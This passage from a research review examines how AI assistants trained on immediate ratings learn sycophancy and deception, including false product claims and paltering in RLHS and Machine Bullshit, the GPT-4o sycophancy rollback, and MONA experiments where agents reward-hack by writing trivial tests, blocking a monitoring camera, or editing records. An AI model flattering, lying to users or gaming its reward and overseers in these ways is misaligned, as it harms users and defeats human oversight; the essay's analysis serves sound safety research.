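All these methods learn from simulated users. Wu and colleagues tell theirs to be vague at first and to save effort, and ITPO's simulated students and writers get similar instructions so that the assistant can ask for clarification. Asking therefore works well in training partly because the designers set up the simulated users this way.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained one assistant with a language model playing the user, and another with a user model fine-tuned on messages from real users. Both assistants learned from scores for whole conversations, so they had the same horizon.

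The first assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with the simulated user from its training, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the more realistic simulated user. In a study, 283 people preferred its replies to the untrained model's 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

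This seems to conflict with CollabLLM's user study, which followed a similar procedure. But Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a different reward, and their participants chose between two replies at every turn, before seeing how either would affect the rest of the conversation. Ratings made this way undervalue clarifying questions, so they may have hidden some of the benefit.

A larger role-playing model didn't reliably produce a better assistant, though a larger fine-tuned simulator did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why. It compares 31 simulators with 451 people and finds that simulated users were too cooperative, seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. Zhang, Bao and colleagues concede that their simulated user is cooperative and that their gains are probably an upper limit.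 That user's wishes also never change, whereas a real shopper may discover a preference while looking at the options.

### The cost of simulating each reply

CollabLLM simulates three continuations of up to two turns each, so one candidate reply can require six simulated user messages, six further replies and three rounds of scoring. Comparing two candidates doubles this. Wu and colleagues limit the window because continuing every conversation to its end would take too much computation. The extra computation is needed only during training.

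ITPO runs eight complete conversations from each starting prompt and learns from their outcomes, rather than branching after every reply. DialogGRPO simulates its users once, before training, but then learns only from the questions in its graph. Its developers concede that the graph covers few of the possible conversations. The model that proposes those questions can also see the missing facts, so the lookahead value assumes well-aimed follow-up questions, which the trained assistant may not ask.

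### When the score rewards asking

CollabLLM's conversation score is a proxy. The instructions for its interactivity judge reserve the top rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so the reward can favour questions whether or not they help. In the writing task, CollabLLM improved on the untrained model by 0.046 in similarity to the target article and by 0.46 in interactivity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score adds the two as the formula does, interactivity contributed ten times as much to the improvement as similarity did.

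The length penalty also stops growing after 2,000 tokens at $\lambda = 0.0005$, so further unnecessary questions don't increase it. CollabLLM's maths conversations averaged 2,370 tokens.

In a test on questions about short stories, CollabLLM asked for clarification more often than the untrained model, even when the question was clear. It asked on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Its accuracy in deciding whether to ask still improved, from 53.3% to 62.6%, when both kinds of question counted equally.

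Measures of task success can also be misleading. BLEU rewards similarity to one target article, so a better article with different wording can score lower. CollabLLM's simulated writer can see the target, so the assistant could score well by getting the writer to reveal the article's wording. Wu and colleagues tell the simulated writer not to copy the article, and the ITPO team has its judge discard any text supplied by the user.

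An alternative is to leave engagement out of the reward. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the assistant can ask a question or write a hidden draft. After each draft, it predicts the user's reply and revises the draft if it expects a complaint. The reward is only task success minus a small penalty for the user's effort. The assistant learns to predict replies separately, from a simulated user's actual replies.

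With the same reward, training the predictions improved task scores and reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. The method adds work whenever someone uses the assistant, because the assistant has to write the hidden drafts and predictions. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged the assistant to ask more questions, its task scores fell in mathematics, coding and writing.

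## Ratings given after the user sees the outcome

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

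In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the mechanism. ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

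Users rate business advice before they open the business, so a thumbs-up is another early measurement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a chatbot already in public use, found that the timing of ratings caused two other problems. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the model learned to favour flattery. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies.

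### Return visits favoured the same version

Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and says it trusted the users' reaction.

The A/B tests apparently measured return visits as well as immediate approval. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI compared a handful of candidate versions, and the one it chose stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. A return visit is a later outcome than a thumbs-up, but here it favoured the same flattering model. Neither account describes return rates as part of the training reward. OpenAI used them to choose between finished models, which is a weaker form of optimisation than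 training on them.

The April reward signal can't be the whole explanation, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as the company's chief executive acknowledged at the time.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In August, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, which it didn't describe, and that it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

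### What an immediate rating measures

The usual way to train an assistant on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies or conversations, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the assistant gives advice, a rating given right after the conversation depends on how the user expects things to turn out. The assistant has just influenced that expectation, so it can earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic.

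Their alternative is to show raters the outcome first. To compare the two kinds of rating, let $s$ be the relevant facts about the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $EU(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect if the facts are $s$ and the user acts as $z$ leads them to. The foresight value is

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

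where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the user believes about the facts. The hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

where $P^W$ is the belief of a separate world model, a program that predicts what happens after the user acts. In both formulas the assistant influences what the user does. Only in the first does it also influence what the user expects to get.

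Liang and colleagues score the benefit of a purchase. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price among suitable items divided by the price paid, so paying 400 when the cheapest suitable item costs 300 scores 0.75.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. Set A has 8K and costs 400. Set B costs 300, but the shop's records don't give its resolution, and 30% of such sets have 8K. If the assistant explains this, the customer buys A. That purchase scores 0.75 if B has 8K and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.925. If the assistant claims that B has 8K, the customer buys B and expects a score of 1. The purchase actually scores 1 if B has 8K and -1 if it doesn't, so the true average is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$.

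| What the assistant says about B | Customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| resolution unknown | A | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| has 8K | B | 1 | −0.4 |

An immediate rating favours the lie, and a rating based on the outcome strongly favours the truth.

### Keeping the conversation out of the simulation

Companies can't wait for thousands of people to make bad purchases, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. For this to work, the assistant's statements must affect the simulated outcome only through the user's decision. If a language model simulates the outcome with the conversation in its prompt, it might treat the assistant's false claim that B has 8K as true and describe a satisfied customer, which would reward the lie again. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt prevents this.

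The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. If it wrongly gives B a 60% chance of having 8K, the lie scores 0.2 and the truth 0.85. The lie scores higher only if the simulator's estimate of that chance is above 8/9, and nothing the assistant says can change that estimate.

An assistant can still exploit an error that the simulator makes consistently. If the simulator gives every set with missing details a 95% chance of having 8K, the lie scores 0.9 and the truth about 0.76, so the assistant will learn to recommend such sets. The independence condition also applies only to the outcome. Raters see the conversation too, so a charming manner can still influence them.

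Comparisons cause a further problem because they record which outcome was better but not by how much. Suppose 60% of sets like B have 8K. Claiming that B has it is still bad advice, because the average score is 0.2 with the claim and 0.85 without it. But in 60% of comparisons, the customer who believed the lie gets a suitable set for 300, while the other customer pays 400. Raters who always pick the better outcome would therefore prefer the lie in most comparisons. The problem would be smaller if raters chose less consistently when the difference was small, because a saving of 100 would then sway them less than an unsuitable television.

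Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. If rewards vary by at most $R$ and the rater sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the measured difference between two assistants is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

of the difference over an unlimited future. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $R = 1$, this limit is about 6.8 after 20 steps and 0.11 after 100. The proof treats ordinary RLHF as the case $N = 0$, in which the rater ignores the future. It therefore supports a longer window, but it doesn't address raters who consider the future and are too hopeful about it, which was the original complaint.

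### Training on simulated purchases

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), like CollabLLM, replaces the immediate rating with one based on a simulated future. Its simulation continues past the end of the conversation to the user's decision and its result.

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario offers three options, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant can see this information, but the customer can see at most the prices.

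A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It talks to the assistants of two shops and decides what, if anything, to buy from each. It then says which shop served it better, either right away (the immediate condition) or after learning how the purchases turned out (the hindsight condition). For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the assistants on 1,200 further scenarios.

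The researchers used two training algorithms. With PPO, the assistant keeps producing new replies, and a reward model trained on the comparisons scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Hindsight also had two levels. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only limited facts, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement. With full hindsight, which the paper calls "oracle," the customer also learns about the other options.

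The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Training ratings | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Under PPO with immediate ratings, satisfaction was equivalent to 4.94 out of 5. But only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing. As training continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell, as usually happens when a proxy is optimized harder. DPO did less damage than PPO, perhaps because it learns only from existing conversations and can't search for new ways to please the rater.

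Hindsight made utility positive under both algorithms. An average of 0.18 is closer to the maximum than it looks, because in some scenarios no option is suitable and the best score is 0, which keeps the maximum average below 1. When Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes under PPO, utility was 0.12, so even a weak simulator removed most of the harm.

Liang and colleagues report the other results only in charts. In restaurant and course advice, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight ratings raised utility substantially. In the shopping task, satisfaction and utility matched more closely with full hindsight than with partial hindsight.

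One failure shows why full hindsight can help. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two were suitable, at \$950 and \$770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, resulting in a score of $770/950 = 0.81$. The customer had no reason to complain, because the machine had adjustable racks and the customer never learned about the cheaper one. Extending the simulation by a year wouldn't have revealed the omission, because the customer would still have lacked information about the alternatives.

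### What the immediate ratings taught

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same group, looks more closely at the assistants trained on immediate ratings but doesn't test the hindsight method. The researchers varied whether the cheapest item in each shopping scenario had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that it did.

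| The feature was | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant's "yes" was weak evidence that an item had the feature. If half of the cheapest items have the feature, a yes from the original model is right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for the trained model.

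The assistant could have lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them. To find out which, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities it gave each answer as a measure of its beliefs. Its beliefs stayed fairly accurate, but its claims to customers matched them much less closely than before.

Besides outright false claims, the researchers looked for paltering, which means misleading with true statements, such as by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering was more common and nearly twice as harmful. Replies that contained it lowered the customer's utility by an estimated 0.89, compared with 0.49 before. A fact-checker who tested each sentence separately would miss paltering, but a rating based on the outcome can reflect it if the customer buys the wrong thing.

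### The same comparison with real customers

Liang and colleagues tested the assistants on 200 participants recruited online, giving each a shopping task with one requirement. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price and then chose whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then decided whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

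| Measure | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| first rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were practically equal, so an A/B test based on them would have given no reason to prefer either one. The ratings differed only after people learned what they had bought. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases turned out.

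The difference in utility is large, but the study used only ten scenarios, and everyone who asked the same assistant about the same item received the same prepared reply. With twenty people in each scenario, the study gives a good estimate of how customers react to those replies. The 1,200 simulated tests are better evidence of how the assistants would behave in other scenarios.

A separate study checked whether the simulated customer behaves like real ones. Thirty people compared the two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time. The model also made the same purchase decisions as people in 95% of cases. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a simulator that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 6% of such studies.

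### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues then ran several tests of honesty and privacy on models trained only on shopping. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to draw false answers from language models. The hindsight version answered more of them correctly than the version trained on immediate ratings. HaluEval tests whether the model can detect invented information in a text, and TrustLLM is a broader set of tests. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B.

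| Test | Before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, avoiding invented facts | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

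In every row, immediate ratings made the model worse than it had been before training, and hindsight ratings made it better. But most of the gains over the original model are small. Guessing would score 0.50 on HaluEval, so none of the three versions is good at that task.

The results also don't show that the model became more honest in general. In the shop, the hindsight-trained assistant learned to admit when a detail was missing. If this made it more cautious overall, it might also refuse more requests for private data, which would explain the largest gain in the table. Testing how often it refuses harmless requests would help separate caution from honesty.

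### Slower outcomes and real users

No independent group seems to have replicated RLHS so far. The experiments also used outcomes that are easy to simulate, since after a purchase the simulator only has to check whether the item has a particular feature. Career or medical advice can lead to a long series of further decisions, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture these. They also note that users can value the same outcome differently. Their assistants were small even at the time of publication, and a more capable one might be better at finding the simulator's errors.

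A few researchers have started to collect later ratings from real users. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away and again when they open an email on a related subject, which may mean they have acted on the answer. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

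People mostly lowered their ratings the second time. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

This is weak evidence that immediate ratings are too high in general. The fall in trust was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$), and the researchers tested five kinds of rating, which makes it more likely that one such result would occur by chance. Most of the conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was predictable once it is known. A rater with this bias would blame an assistant for unforeseeable bad luck. Repeated questions may also have made people more critical, and one participant said that the surveys had drawn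 attention to the chatbot's tendency to agree.

Two days may also be too short. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that ratings from a single session reward smooth and soothing conversation even when the user would benefit from disagreement. A month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives this some support. It randomly assigned people to chatbots that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with them. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during conversations, by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit faded with repeated use, and the study found no improvement in psychological and social health. Ratings after each conversation would have favoured the relationship-seeking chatbots, and simulating one decision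 at a time would probably have missed the fading.

Flattery is even harder to catch, because the user may never see an outcome that contradicts it. Someone who buys the wrong television finds out when they switch it on, but someone who is told that a soggy cereal cafe has potential would have to open one to learn that it doesn't. Until then, they may keep returning to the chatbot that praised the idea. A rater could learn how the cafe would probably do from a simulator, but not from how often users return to the chatbot. Rewarding real long-term satisfaction could also encourage an assistant to manipulate its users over many conversations, which is a common objection to training on outcomes.

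## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent that learns from later outcomes has a reason to bring about whatever counts as a good outcome, even by interfering with how the designer measures it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes to remove that reason by keeping the agent short-sighted. Training optimises one step at a time, and an overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.

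MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undesired reward. For example, it might block a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected. Such plans are hard to spot because each step can look harmless and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. MONA is supposed to work even if the overseer never notices that a hack is possible.

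### The two objectives

Ordinary training chooses each action to maximise the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T\right]$$

MONA chooses it to maximise

$$r_t + r^A_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The approval is a foresight bonus, and the agent's own discount factor is 0.

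The formula is the same as in the extreme case of heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. In that case, an accurate guess gave waiting an immediate score of 1.548 in take-or-wait, compared with 1 for taking. Cheng and colleagues shortened the horizon to speed up learning, whereas MONA keeps it short for safety. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy for the original task if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy.

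The overseer doesn't have to be perfect. An expert might take the 1 half the time but always finish the wait after starting it, earning an average of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.548 = 1.274$. If the approval is what the expert would earn from the next state, the agent compares 1 with 1.548 and always waits. An agent trained this way does at least as well as the expert in any task, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert.

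### What the agent has reason to control

The safety argument uses a diagram with arrows from each action to everything it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward included in its objective.

Under ordinary training, an action can earn later rewards through its effects on every later state, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states. Under MONA, an action can earn only the immediate reward and the approval, and it affects both only through its immediate result. The agent may still know how to prepare a hack for later, but training doesn't reward it for the preparation.

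The theorem doesn't rule out the agent gaining approval by making an action look better than it is. It also assumes that the overseer doesn't calculate the approval from what happens later. If the overseer did, the action could again influence what the agent's objective counts by changing later states.

### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that had to solve a programming problem in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

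Another copy of the model judged the tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The judge didn't consider whether the tests covered the problem well, so the agent could cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

Suppose the judge gives full marks, worth 0.1 of a point, to both varied and trivial tests, and the agent's program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, ordinary training gives a reward of $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ for varied tests and $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to make them trivial.

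Both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether the program's score affected the training of the test-writing step. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They trained on 649 problems with ten random seeds for each method and measured real performance with separate, high-quality tests.

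During the first 300 to 400 training steps, both agents got better at programming. After about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and wrote much better programs. Both agents had tried writing trivial tests during training, so MONA's advantage wasn't just that its agent never came across the trick.

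In the example with two equal scores of 0.1, though, MONA doesn't reward good coverage either, so it doesn't change the model's existing habits. The judge may even score easy tests slightly higher, because they are less likely to contain mistakes. If two of ten varied tests have a valid input but a wrong output, the ten average $(8 + 2 \times 0.3)/10 = 0.86$, while ten trivial tests average 1. Longer training with this approval might therefore push a MONA agent towards easy tests too.

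In a second task, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Its decisions came to depend on the applicant's nationality under ordinary training, despite a monitor, but not under MONA.

### A box in front of the camera

The third experiment used a small simulated grid, which allowed longer plans to be studied. The grid has four rows and four columns, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

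The agent can cheat by pushing a box into the camera's line of sight. The episode then continues after the first box goes in, and the agent can score again. Cheating returns $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ even if it takes all 50 steps, while the intended behaviour always returns less than 1.

To imitate a good overseer, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy under a reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They used that policy's value function as the approval. The agent also received the flawed reward.

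*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the data released with the original PPO experiments. With ordinary training, the agent ended up hacking in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped doing this and learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as an agent starting from scratch.

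They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, using an exact planning method instead of PPO. With a horizon of one step and perfect approval, the agent didn't hack. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

They also added random noise to the approval. A wasted step lowers the true value by only about 0.01 or 0.02, so a fairly small error can hide whether a step was useful. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. But even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it performed well without hacking.

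Without any approval, the agent again needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval did, so an overseer whose approval is noisy enough can be worse than no overseer.

The safe range of horizons also depends on the hack. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. A designer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't work out this limit, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

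A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. In a three-step task constructed to show this, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The short-sighted agent does better because the action that looks best immediately happens to be best in the long run. A myopic agent could also take the first step of a hack by chance, so MONA can't guarantee that hacking never occurs.

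### Hacking returns when outcomes decide the approval

In the experiment that matters most for hindsight bonuses, Farquhar and colleagues changed the approval in the loan task. After the agent's first step, a copy of the model that no longer learned finished the task, and the score of that simulated ending became the approval for the step. Training still optimised only one step at a time, but the agent soon learned to influence the copy's decision, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

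The test-writing example shows why this can happen. Suppose a frozen copy of the agent writes the programs, and the approval for a set of tests is the share of those tests that the copy's program passes. Varied tests then earn 0.7 and trivial ones earn 1. The agent's horizon is still one step, but the approval now includes the later payoff, so the agent again has an incentive to write trivial tests. Because the copy is frozen, the agent can't coordinate with its own future behaviour, but it can still learn how the copy responds.

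This kind of approval is a hindsight bonus based on a simulated outcome. CollabLLM gives its chat assistant a similar reward by simulating the rest of each conversation and scoring the result. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 gives little protection if the reward already includes the later outcome. It doesn't show that every such bonus leads to hacking, because it used a single two-step task that the researchers had designed so that hacking would earn more reward.

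Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to form the approval, from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | What the agent could still exploit |
|---|---|
| predicts how they would finish the task themselves | the overseer's mistakes about that action |
| predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | the overseer's mistakes about that action |
| asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't notice |
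| finishes the task themselves in a simulator | hacks that the overseer completes without realising it |
| lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | any hack that works in the simulator |
| lets the agent finish the task in the real world | everything that ordinary training allows |

The main experiments used the second kind of approval, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. The safest kind is very restrictive because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan, but people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made or carried out themselves.

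A prediction market is risky because traders try to forecast the score the agent will receive. If they see that a hack will succeed, they bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the hack without knowing that it was one.

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out step rewards that a designer works out backwards from the final result. This excludes the hindsight credit methods for language-model agents, which set step rewards that way.

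### Distorted predictions and arranged outcomes

MONA and RLHS, the method that shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge an assistant's advice, seem to lead to opposite recommendations. Liang and colleagues distrust ratings based on predictions because the assistant can make the rater too optimistic, and RLHS removes the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned that an agent rewarded for outcomes can arrange them to get better ratings, so MONA removes the incentive to influence later results.

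The television shop illustrates both problems. Suppose the assistant falsely claims that a cheap set has 8K resolution. An overseer who knows no more than the customer might approve of this advice, and MONA wouldn't help, because the lie works in a single step. A rating given after the purchase would penalise the lie, and so would an overseer who could look up the set's resolution in advance. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the evaluator depends on the agent for information.

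Now suppose the assistant can also edit the shop's product records, which the training system uses to check whether a purchase was suitable. The assistant changes the entry from "unknown" to "8K" and then recommends the set. The edit earns nothing until there is a sale, and the sale fails the check without the edit, but together they earn the top score from an outcome-based rating. An overseer who had to judge the edit in advance would have no reason to approve it, even if they hadn't thought of this particular trick.

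The assistants in the RLHS experiments couldn't do anything like this, because they only talked, and nothing they said could change the facts that decided whether a purchase was suitable. Under those conditions, hindsight has a large benefit and little danger of an arranged outcome. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent acts over many steps in an environment that includes the measuring equipment or the people whose later ratings count.

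Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for flattery, which is a single-step hack. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, which gives human evaluators tools or AI assistance to help them judge harder work. The argument depends on that help being good enough, because an overseer who is easy to fool and never learns the outcome would keep approving the 8K lie.

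A compromise is to show the overseer only the immediate result of each action. In the discussion under their post, Farquhar and colleagues recommend this for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see which page opened after a click, but not how the whole task turned out. Even this limited view would prevent many simple mistakes.

### An overseer learned from examples

The camera experiment used an overseer that had the exact right policy. Real overseers don't have this, so Heath replaced it with a learned one in March 2026. One small model estimated the probability that an action came from an episode of intended behaviour, and another the probability that it came from an episode of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

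| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,500 |

The absence of hacking in the bottom row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. This agent could hardly do anything, with an average return of −0.363, where an episode that uses all 50 steps without success returns −0.5. It had less than a six-hundredth of the other two agents' training, so its low rate of intended behaviour doesn't show that learned approval is inadequate. With more training, it might learn the task or start to hack.

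Heath tried other learned overseers and horizons of one and four steps, and none of these runs went back to heavy hacking. Most configurations had only one run, and training was short, lasting up to about 3,000 steps.

The design also gives up part of MONA's appeal. Training the model that recognises hacking requires correctly labelled examples of hacking, but MONA was supposed to help designers who can't tell when an agent is hacking, and they wouldn't have those labels.

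### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't discover a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. The standard example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it, but it turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a surprising strategy that wins is a good one. With a flawed reward, a surprising strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

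Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against using MONA to train the systems of the time, and recommended improving monitoring first. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose failures people could no longer detect reliably. They made an exception for cases where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

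Overseeing every step could also take a lot of work. In ordinary training, a designer only has to recognise a good result, and the learning algorithm works out which actions led to it. With MONA, the overseer has to estimate the value of each action in advance. Because approval is needed only in training, the overseer can take much longer than the agent, and can get help from other AI systems. One suggestion in the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post is to have two AI systems argue about which of two possible steps is better, while a human decides which system is right and marks down steps that are hard to understand.

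A commenter there objected that such training would produce actions that impress the judges but achieve nothing. The reply was that most errors should do limited damage. If an agent is booking a table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the next sensible action is to go back, and the overseer is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The agent would be inefficient but not useless. This is plausible for web pages, where the overseer can see that nothing has happened yet, but less reassuring for tasks where progress is hard to see.

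MONA doesn't discourage hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the stored answer. The length penalty, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this, because such programs are long. Designers can limit the damage by making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, though the steps might have to be very small for a highly capable agent.

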